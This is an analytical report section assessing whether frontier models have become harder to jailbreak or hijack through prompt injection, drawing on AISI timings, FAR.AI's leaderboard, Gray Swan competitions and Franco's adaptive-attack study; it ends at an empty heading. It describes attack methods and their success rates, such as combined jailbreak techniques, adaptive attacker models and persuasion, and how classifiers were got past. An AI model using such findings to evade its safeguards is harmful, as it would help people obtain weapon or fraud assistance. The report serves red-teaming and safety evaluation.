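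For the models that withstood the attacks, Timm and colleagues calculate a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, "if it exists". The bound therefore doesn't show that such a jailbreak exists. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed, so an attacker guessing at random would need more than 300 tries on average. The bound doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to the model's answers, as human experts routinely do.

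GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's testing, but AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its own testing. AISI had better access and could adapt its attacks, and FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported.

OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. The best jailbreak from its automated search at first succeeded on 10% of tasks in a cybersecurity test, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking switched off, the same jailbreak succeeded on 83% of tasks, almost the same as the model's score without it, so the jailbreak itself barely reduced the model's capability.

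The 2026 Singapore Consensus seems to support both halves of this view. It credits developers with greatly increasing the effort that attackers need, but it also says that safeguards on biological and chemical capabilities "can be consistently circumvented" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). AISI's timings fit both statements, since its experts have always got past the safeguards but have sometimes had to work much longer to do so.

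### Investment and capability

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. The team has not yet seen evidence that safeguards have improved mainly because models have become more intelligent. Davies recalls that some people once thought a smart enough model would understand what an attacker was doing and refuse to help.

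AISI supports this with data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a science test. The R² was 0.097, which means that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but the effect was far too small to explain a 40-fold change.

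The competition is not decisive evidence. GPQA covers only one kind of ability, and Davies calls it a flawed benchmark. The competition measured robustness by the success rate of attacks on AI agents, not by the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. AISI has shown that capability explains little, but it publishes no figures for what companies spent, so it has not directly measured the effect of investment.

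The model that took five hours to jailbreak for biology and 10 minutes for other harms is better evidence. Both tests used the same model, so general capability cannot explain why one took 30 times as long. The obvious explanation is that its developer had concentrated on biology. The improvements also came after developers introduced extra safety training, classifiers such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of universal jailbreaks, which again suggests that safeguards were responsible.

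OpenAI's own tests provide a smaller example. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5, but it responded safely to a slightly smaller share of the most serious biology requests (94.3%, down from 95.8%), not counting any protection from the monitors around it. The share of harmless biology requests it answered without refusing unnecessarily rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI had adjusted the training to improve the boundary between the two kinds of request, so the changes probably reflect where the company chose to draw that line much more than the model's capability.

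A more capable model can be easier to attack. AISI points out that such a model may understand things that a weaker monitoring model does not, so a company that upgrades the main model but not the monitor could make its system less secure.

Still, capability and investment are hard to separate completely. One of the improvements AISI lists is OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a form of safety training in which the model reasons about the rules before it answers. A company has to pay for this training, but it would achieve little with a model that reasons badly. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's stronger refusals to new training techniques and further investment in the model's own safeguards, but Astra was also the most capable model it had broadly released, and OpenAI has not published a test showing how much the safeguards work and the added capability each contributed.

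## What the falling attack success rate measures

The International AI Safety Report's main quantitative evidence that attacks have become harder is a chart in the Second Key Update and the 2026 edition. It shows the success rate of "prompt injection" within ten attempts falling across major models released since spring 2024.

The chart is fairly good evidence that newer models resist a particular set of attacks from early 2025 better than older models. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks and provides little evidence about attackers who invent new methods.

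### The competition

The attacks came from a public competition that Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The researchers later tested 19 models with a selection of the successful attacks, and some accounts mistakenly give that number for the competition.

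The competition had 44 scenarios, each of which gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules. An attack succeeded if it made the agent commit a "policy violation", meaning the agent broke the rule the scenario was about. For example, a medical clerk was not supposed to reveal one patient's records to another, and a sales agent was not supposed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. Other violations included writing malicious code and scams. AI judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes.

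About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but participants eventually got every model to commit every kind of violation they tried to elicit. The success rate also depends on how participants chose to compete for the $171,800 in prizes. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, so participants who found a weakness had a reason to keep using it.

### From the competition to the chart

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to make a benchmark, a standard test they could run on any model. Gray Swan later ran it on 23 models from several companies, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contains the results behind the Report's chart.

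The chart's captions describe the test inaccurately. One outside firm gave all the models the same test, but Bengio and colleagues attribute the success rates to "AI developers", which suggests that each company tested its own models. The results are therefore more comparable than the caption implies. According to Anthropic, each point shows the share of target behaviours that at least one of up to ten attacks produced, whereas the captions describe it as the proportion of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts.

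Both captions say the tests took place "shortly after release". This can't be true of the oldest models, because the attacks did not exist until March 2025. A model from May 2024 was at least ten months old when it was tested.

The decline was probably less steep than it looks. The benchmark includes up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, so it tests the models in the competition partly on attacks that had already worked on them. It tests later models only on attacks that people had developed against other models.

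The benchmark has about 107 attacks per behaviour. If five had already worked on a particular model, and the testers picked ten of the 107 at random, they would have about a 39% chance of picking at least one of the five. By this rough calculation, the advantage for newer models is large enough to affect the chart, although it can't be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues found that the attacks also worked well on two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

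The original study was also less optimistic about the trend. Zou and colleagues compared their 19 models by release date and concluded that progress in robustness "remains limited". Most of the models committed nearly all the violations within ten attempts, whereas Bengio and colleagues say that attackers succeed "about half the time". That figure is far too low for the models in the original study, so it probably describes the newer or better-defended models on the Report's chart.

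Anthropic's system card contains other evidence of modest progress. In a test where the model operated a computer, attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time against Sonnet 4 and 22.0% against its successor, Sonnet 4.5. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, the rate was 17.4% for both. The improvement was larger in a test of general tool use, where the rate without safeguards fell from 9.4% to 4.0%. Anthropic describes the models' resistance as "slightly improved", much as the Second Key Update describes success rates as falling "slightly".

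Anthropic could choose which results to publish and had a reason to include a benchmark on which its new model did best. However, the dates in the captions exclude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, so its result does not explain the decline on the Report's chart. The Report does not explain why the other models were "major" enough to include.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The text around the chart discusses safeguards against harmful requests in general, but the competition covered both direct attacks by the user and indirect attacks, which are prompt injections in the strict sense.

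Even some of the direct attacks only made an agent break a rule set by its instructions, whereas a jailbreak usually means persuading a model to do something it would generally refuse, such as writing a scam. For example, the agent in the competition was told not to sell insulin for more than $35, but a model has no general reason to refuse such a sale. None of the competition's four categories was specifically about biological or chemical weapons, where companies have invested most in safeguards.

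In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call prompt injections and jailbreaks "fundamentally different problems", although they note that some attack and defence methods are similar for both.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in what a defence has to recognise. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so an output filter can look for them. A prompt injection may only make an assistant mark an email as read. That action is wrong only because the user did not want it, so a filter for dangerous content would be little help.

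Defenders against prompt injection have their own advantage, though. Developers can train a model to treat a web page as information and never as instructions, or design the system so that text from the page cannot trigger important actions. They can't do the same for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

Progress against either prompt injection or jailbreaks is therefore only weak evidence of progress against the other. Some overlap is likely, since a model that is better at recognising manipulation should resist both. But a company could make prompt injection much less successful by teaching its models to ignore instructions in documents, without making jailbreaks any harder.

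Whether direct or indirect attacks succeed more often seems to depend on which attacks the testers select. In the competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. But Anthropic reported that when Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 and its competitors with a selection of the competition's attacks, adding direct attacks and jailbreaks to the indirect ones raised the success rate for every model.

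### What ten attempts can show

Whether a 50% success rate within ten attempts is good or bad depends on what would happen on the eleventh. If every attempt has the same chance of success, $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is:

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all the attempts fail. If $P(10)$ is 50%, then $p$ is about 6.7%, because 0.933 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.5. The chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed about 99.9% of the time.

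The same 50% could also mean that half the targets always fall and the other half never do. More attempts would then achieve nothing.

| Attempts | Every target has a 6.7% chance of falling each time | Half the targets always fall and half never do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

The Report's chart would show the same attack success rate for both models. A company choosing between them would want to tell them apart, because a patient attacker could get almost anything from the first model but would fail on half the targets with the second.

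Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 help show which case is more realistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's scores on Gray Swan's benchmark after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Anthropic also reports tests in which an automated attacker called Shade had up to 200 attempts to refine its attack on a coding agent. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt success rate. In the coding tests, both models used extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts.

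| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 17.7% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 70.0% |

The benchmark results fall between the two cases. Over the first ten attempts, the success rate rises almost as fast as it would if the attempts were independent, but by a hundred attempts it is far below that level. A mixture of the two cases fits the numbers very well. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%, the success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. This is only a weak test of the idea, since a formula with two adjustable numbers will often come close to three results.

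The benchmark has a limited supply of attacks, so the success rate may level off because testers run out of promising ones. An attacker who can invent more is not limited in this way, so the 37% of targets that withstood the test may not be safe.

The coding results are better evidence that some targets really are harder than others, because Shade can change its attacks and still made much less progress over 200 attempts than the formula predicts.

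Attackers who learn from their failures can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a group of cooperating AI agents, which succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have risen to only about 26%. The test had only 100 scenarios, so the difference could be partly chance, but it is what one would expect if the agents were improving their attacks as they went.

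The choice of ten attempts also affects how much progress the chart shows. In Anthropic's coding tests, a single attempt was about 59 times less likely to succeed against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4.5, but an attacker with 200 attempts was only seven times less likely to succeed. Ten is a reasonable compromise for a chart with one number per model, but it doesn't represent any particular attacker very well. An attacker who uses a program can make thousands of attempts.

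By contrast, someone who plants instructions on a popular web page may get only one attempt at each agent that reads it, but could reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works 0.5% of the time, it will hijack about 50 of them.

### Old attacks and new ones

Testing every model with the same attacks means that differences in scores can't be attributed to more skilled attackers. But a model trained on similar attacks may do well on the benchmark and still fail against new ones, which is the usual weakness of adversarial training. Anthropic warns in its system card for Opus 4.5 that a fixed collection of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

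Zou and colleagues planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private so that developers could not prepare for the test. This helps, but many of the attacks resembled each other, and some worked on several models with only small changes, so a developer who had seen a few could probably guess others.

A second competition in late 2025 collected new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. All the attacks were indirect, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide what it had done from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

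About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, almost the same as in the first competition. These raw success rates cannot establish a trend in either direction, because the tasks, the models and the definition of success had all changed. The first competition included direct attacks, and its participants did not have to conceal anything.

Opus 4.5's results better indicate how well a strong model withstood fresh attacks. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, whereas they succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If the attempts on Opus 4.5 had been evenly spread and independent, each with the same 0.5% chance of success, the expected number would have been about 30. Some targets again seem to have been much harder than others.

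Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that succeeded on one model worked on others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

This is a serious problem for a chart based on attacks from early 2025. If people developed most of those attacks against weaker models, a newer model could have a very low attack success rate without being especially hard to break. Testers would need to develop attacks against the newer model to find out how hard it is to break.

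The organisers share successful attacks with the companies whose models they worked on. The companies can then fix the weaknesses, but the same attacks become less useful for measuring progress later. The organisers therefore repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection, there have been five further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. New rounds keep the test useful, but they can show a trend only if the organisers include some of the older models each time.

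### Whether the decline continued in 2026

On tests like the one in the Report's chart, success rates kept falling, and by much more than "slightly". In November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 63% of the time within a hundred attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives a rate of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero for a hundred. That test used 19 scenarios and may not be exactly the same as the earlier one, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

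In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Google has made similar progress. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models when testers reuse attacks developed against other models.

Results against attackers who adapt are much less consistent. In November 2025, Shade failed in all 200 attempts to make Opus 4.5, using extended thinking, misbehave while operating a computer, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. Three months later, VentureBeat reported that in a similar setting, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. But in a coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded.

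In May 2026, single attack attempts on Opus 4.8 in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. When the model used a web browser, professional red-teamers hijacked it about 31% of the time without the safeguards.

The attacks probably improved between February and May, since Gray Swan designed Shade to keep getting better. These numbers could also mean that Anthropic's Opus models became worse at resisting prompt injection in coding, though that is a less likely explanation. The published figures do not separate the two, because nobody reports how the older models perform against the newer version of Shade.

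Kurakin and colleagues made this kind of comparison. They used four Gemini models as both attackers and targets, so their results show what happens when only one side improves. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 attempts, with the models in order of release.

| Target | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
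|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Each column keeps the attacker the same, as the Report's chart does, and the attack success rate falls sharply from the oldest target to the newest. Across each row, the strongest attacker succeeds much more often than the others against the same target. A test that used only the three weaker attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score.

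Matching each model with an attacker of its own generation is probably the fairest way to measure how hard attacks have become. The success rates, from the oldest model to the newest, are then 83%, 18%, 27% and 13%. Defence has improved faster than attack over these four models, but most of the gain came between the first two. Argon is also larger than the Flash versions, so its result may partly reflect size.

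The other models in the study did far worse. Argon succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios against each of three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The decline in success rates therefore does not apply to all capable models released in 2026.

These tests also differ from attacks on real products. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's external defences against prompt injection, which would probably have stopped some of the attacks. They also asked for actions irrelevant to the user's task but usually harmless, so a model could not resist just by recognising that an action was dangerous. The study is therefore a good test of whether a model can tell whose instructions to follow, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often the model would agree to help someone build a weapon.

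## Where the improvement holds and where it does not

Only a few developers have made their systems much harder to jailbreak, mainly for requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Someone who wants help with fraud or propaganda, or who switches to another company's model, often faces weaker defences. The International AI Safety Report's statement that attacks have become more difficult is therefore true of some frontier systems and some requests, and tests from 2026 show roughly which ones.

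### Differences between developers

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the most useful comparison of developers. To produce it, Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations of 67 common jailbreak techniques.

The 1,000 random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations, of which 385 (77%) were universal against Grok in at least one area and 231 against Gemini. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, like the slightly newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

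Grok sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers repeated each plain request ten times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 7 of 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons and 4 of 36 about explosives. Fable 5 gave no harmful answers to these requests in any area.

The table shows the estimated cost of using random search to find a universal jailbreak for the two weaker models. It also shows how many of the plain technical requests the company's interface blocked before the model started to answer.

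| Kind of harm | Grok 4.5, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 38.9% | $307 | 2.8% |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | 80.6% | Over $14,200 | 97.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 2.8% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Biology is the only area in which the random search found nothing and both companies blocked most requests at the interface. This suggests that even developers with weak safeguards elsewhere have worked seriously on safeguards for biology, probably using classifiers. Partial blocking seems to achieve much less. Grok's interface stopped more than a third of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was the area in which Grok took the least effort to break.

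Anthropic's interface blocked every plain request to Fable 5 in all five areas. OpenAI's interface blocked at least 80% of plain requests in biology and cyber but under 3% in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every chemistry jailbreak, so most of that resistance must have come from its safety training or a filter that acts later.

The biology results may look slightly better than they should. The researchers checked their automated graders against human judgements of 600 responses and found that the graders missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been quite that even, because ten expert-guided jailbreaks reached 75% in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the test was still more likely to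 overlook a universal jailbreak in biology than in any other area.

Other testers have had more success with biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five exchanges. Their success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. These results may still be consistent with the leaderboard, since getting some information about a weapon is probably much easier than finding one method that gets detailed answers to most of 72 requests.

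The differences between developers predate the leaderboard. In December 2025, Davies said that the UK AI Security Institute needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for others.

They also persist in newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with a weapon. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. For chemical weapons, it is 5.7% and 1.4%. FAR.AI measured something different, so these figures can't show how much Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google still appears to be behind OpenAI. In Gray Swan's public competition that month, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

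### The proposed Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard alongside a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed jailbreaks, alone or combined, can reliably get it to give practical help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Timm and colleagues deliberately set a low standard. It covers only attacks fixed in advance, so a skilled attacker could still easily break a model that meets it. A model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, using defences they have described publicly. The researchers therefore treat failure as strong evidence of poor security and a pass as weak evidence of good security, which seems right.

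They argue that every leading developer needs to meet such a minimum because a terrorist stopped by one company's safeguards can try other companies' models until he finds one that will help. Strong protection on two models out of four may therefore achieve little, unless the other two are so much less capable that they are poor substitutes.

A developer could pass by training its model on the published types of jailbreak without making it much more secure in general. This would still be an improvement for a company whose model was vulnerable to hundreds of them, and FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change. A larger weakness is that the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works "reliably". One that works on 70% of requests in an area doesn't count, though most people would consider it a serious failure.

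### A wider range of harms

Fable 5 did less well when Nicola Franco tested a wider range of harms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first published in June 2026 and later extended to Fable 5.1, used automated attacks on requests in ten categories, from hate speech to child safety. Franco confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1.

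These totals are weak evidence of which model is safest. Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with four types of attack, though one covered only about half the subcategories for Fable 5, and tested Fable 5.1 with two. The totals also count successful attempts, so the same request can appear more than once. A fair comparison uses only the two types of attack that Franco ran in full on all three models, with 15,652 attempts on each.

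| Kind of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Crime and fraud | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |
| Insults, hate speech and discrimination | 5.47% | 4.40% | 12.60% |
| Misinformation and political harm | 3.46% | 3.84% | 7.21% |

Attacks succeeded much more often on some narrower subjects. The success rate was 45.6% for requests to Fable 5.1 for help with psychological manipulation, and 21.7% for requests to Fable 5 for misinformation.

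Four of the five AI judges had to agree that an apparent success was harmful. The judges came from different companies and varied widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the apparent successes harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. Requiring all five to agree lowers the overall rates to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 is the most robust of the three however many votes the rule requires. The order of the other two is less certain, because Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough. The judges saw only the answers that the attacking software had flagged, so they could not catch any that it missed, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand. Fable 5's top ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

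### How one model can pass one test and fail the other

For Fable 5, the main explanation is probably that its classifiers cover only some kinds of harm. Anthropic built them to detect help with weapons and cyberattacks, which is what the leaderboard tests. Most of Franco's categories fall outside that range, so the model relies largely on its safety training there. Fable 5's results fit this explanation well, since attacks almost never succeeded on cybersecurity but often did on misinformation.

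According to Davies, protection that covers only some harms also helps explain why, soon after a company reports that its model is very robust, users can post toxic answers from it.

Coverage can't explain the mixed results for Opus 4.8, though. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in cyber misuse, but Franco's attacks succeeded on 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts overall and 21.9% of those that asked for software exploits.

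Part of the difference is that the leaderboard counts only universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per area and dropped it from that area unless it worked on at least four. The survivors then had to work on at least 12 of another 24 requests, and finally on 54 of 72. If a jailbreak works on each request with probability $q$, its chance of passing the first stage is:

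$$P=\sum_{j=4}^{8}\binom{8}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{8-j}$$

Here $j$ is the number of requests on which the jailbreak works, and $\binom{8}{j}$ is the number of ways to choose $j$ requests out of eight. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing. One that works 8.5% of the time, the success rate of Franco's strongest attack on Opus 4.8, has about a 0.3% chance.

If each of the 1,500 jailbreaks worked 8.5% of the time in all five areas, the first stage's 60,000 requests would yield about 5,100 harmful answers. But only about 20 of the 7,500 jailbreak-area pairings would pass that stage, and almost certainly none would pass the second. The leaderboard would then show no universal jailbreaks for the model, despite its thousands of harmful answers.

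The counting rule probably doesn't account for the whole difference with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. FAR.AI's staff checked 100 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and another 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks, so single successes must also have been rare.

The type of attack probably matters more. FAR.AI's jailbreaks were fixed in advance, whereas Franco's most successful attacks used another AI model to revise each request in response to the target's answers. Franco also tested fixed disguises, though simpler ones than FAR.AI's combinations. On the same requests to Opus 4.8, these disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time, compared with 8.52% for the best adaptive attack, a roughly fiftyfold difference.

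Franco and FAR.AI also had different standards for a harmful answer. FAR.AI required an answer to be relevant, comply with the request and contain at least half the harmful details on a prepared list. Franco's judges only had to agree that the answer was harmful. That rule is sensible for hate speech or harassment, but a vague answer about malicious software could also count as harmful under it.

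The models may also have had different protection in the two tests. FAR.AI used the companies' own APIs. Franco used a third-party gateway and warns that filters and monitoring in real products would make attacks succeed even less often. Some of Anthropic's safeguards were probably active, since 44% of attempts on Fable 5 returned an empty response, but it isn't clear whether all the safeguards were.

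For these reasons, "resisted every jailbreak" and "gave hundreds of harmful answers" can both be accurate descriptions of Fable 5. A common scale would make such results easier to compare. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed one. It grades each jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Many of Franco's successes would presumably score low on scope, but some might score high on capability.

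### Changes between versions

In Franco's matched comparison of Anthropic's models, the attack success rate fell by about half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled in Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was much weaker against simple persuasion, which succeeded 7.63% of the time, up from 0.42% on Fable 5. But the best adaptive attack succeeded about half as often as before on child-safety requests.

Fable 5 leads partly because it answered less often. It responded to 56.1% of the attempts, while Fable 5.1 responded to 76.4% and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. Among attempts that got a response, the adaptive attack succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. Persuasion still succeeded far more often on Fable 5.1 (9.5%) than on Fable 5 (0.7%).

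The unadjusted rates are the right ones for measuring security, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed. The adjusted rates are more useful for predicting what would happen if Anthropic made the model answer more often, as its customers wanted.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) deals with the same problem by combining how many harmful requests a model refuses with how many harmless ones it answers. A model that refused everything would no longer get the best score.

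The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be partly due to a change in the test. The newer attacking model that Franco used against Fable 5.1 may have been more effective. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised success rates for every type of attack, but that the adaptive attack did equally well on both models once they answered. The study's table gives 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, which weakens this argument. Still, a slightly better attacker seems unlikely to explain the eighteenfold increase in the success rate of persuasion. As Franco acknowledges, the direction of the change is more certain than its size, and running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much the attacker contributed.

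Grok's record is also mixed. Ten jailbreaks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, and none of them were against Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, Timm and colleagues found at least about as many universal jailbreaks as before. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed the weakness that worried it most and left the others unfixed.

A company's filters can hide a change in the underlying model. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, although similar versions of earlier models had refused them. Every version with the full safeguards refused all of the requests.

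Customers would have seen no difference between Astra and its predecessors, but anyone who got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model itself. OpenAI responded by updating the model, and the new version refused every request on the task even without the classifiers. A test of the finished product would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to test each layer separately.

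Safeguards can also change after release, so a test result from launch day may no longer describe the system people are using a few months later. SecureBio now regularly repeats a test of 542 biology questions on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This change was good for biologists and concerned only harmless questions.

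### American and Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the best-known comparison of American and Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concludes that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in both security and performance. Werner (2025) reports in *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

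TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for publicly known jailbreaks, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for American models. It also reports a prompt injection test in which DeepSeek's R1 tried to hand over users' login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any filters that DeepSeek might use in its own app. It could not have done the same with closed American models, which attackers can reach only through their developers. The gap between 94% and 8% therefore reflects the safeguards around the models as well as their training. The comparison is still realistic for an attacker, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and avoid the company's filters.

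A US agency also has an interest in how American products compare with a Chinese rival's, but independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion about a newer model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Blocking a public attack is among the easiest improvements a developer can make, so DeepSeek apparently gave it little priority.

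Government reports on Chinese models in 2026 have focused more on what the models can do. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examines how well Kimi K3 develops software exploits. NIST also evaluated DeepSeek V4 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. Someone who gave up on a well-defended American model and switched to DeepSeek would therefore have lost only about eight months of progress.

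A developer's nationality is a poor guide to its models' robustness. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are American, and both did very badly on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did well after more than a year of work on layered defences. Timm and colleagues think this sustained effort explains the difference, and their explanation agrees with the UK institute's view that investment matters more than capability.

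### How the attacker reaches the model

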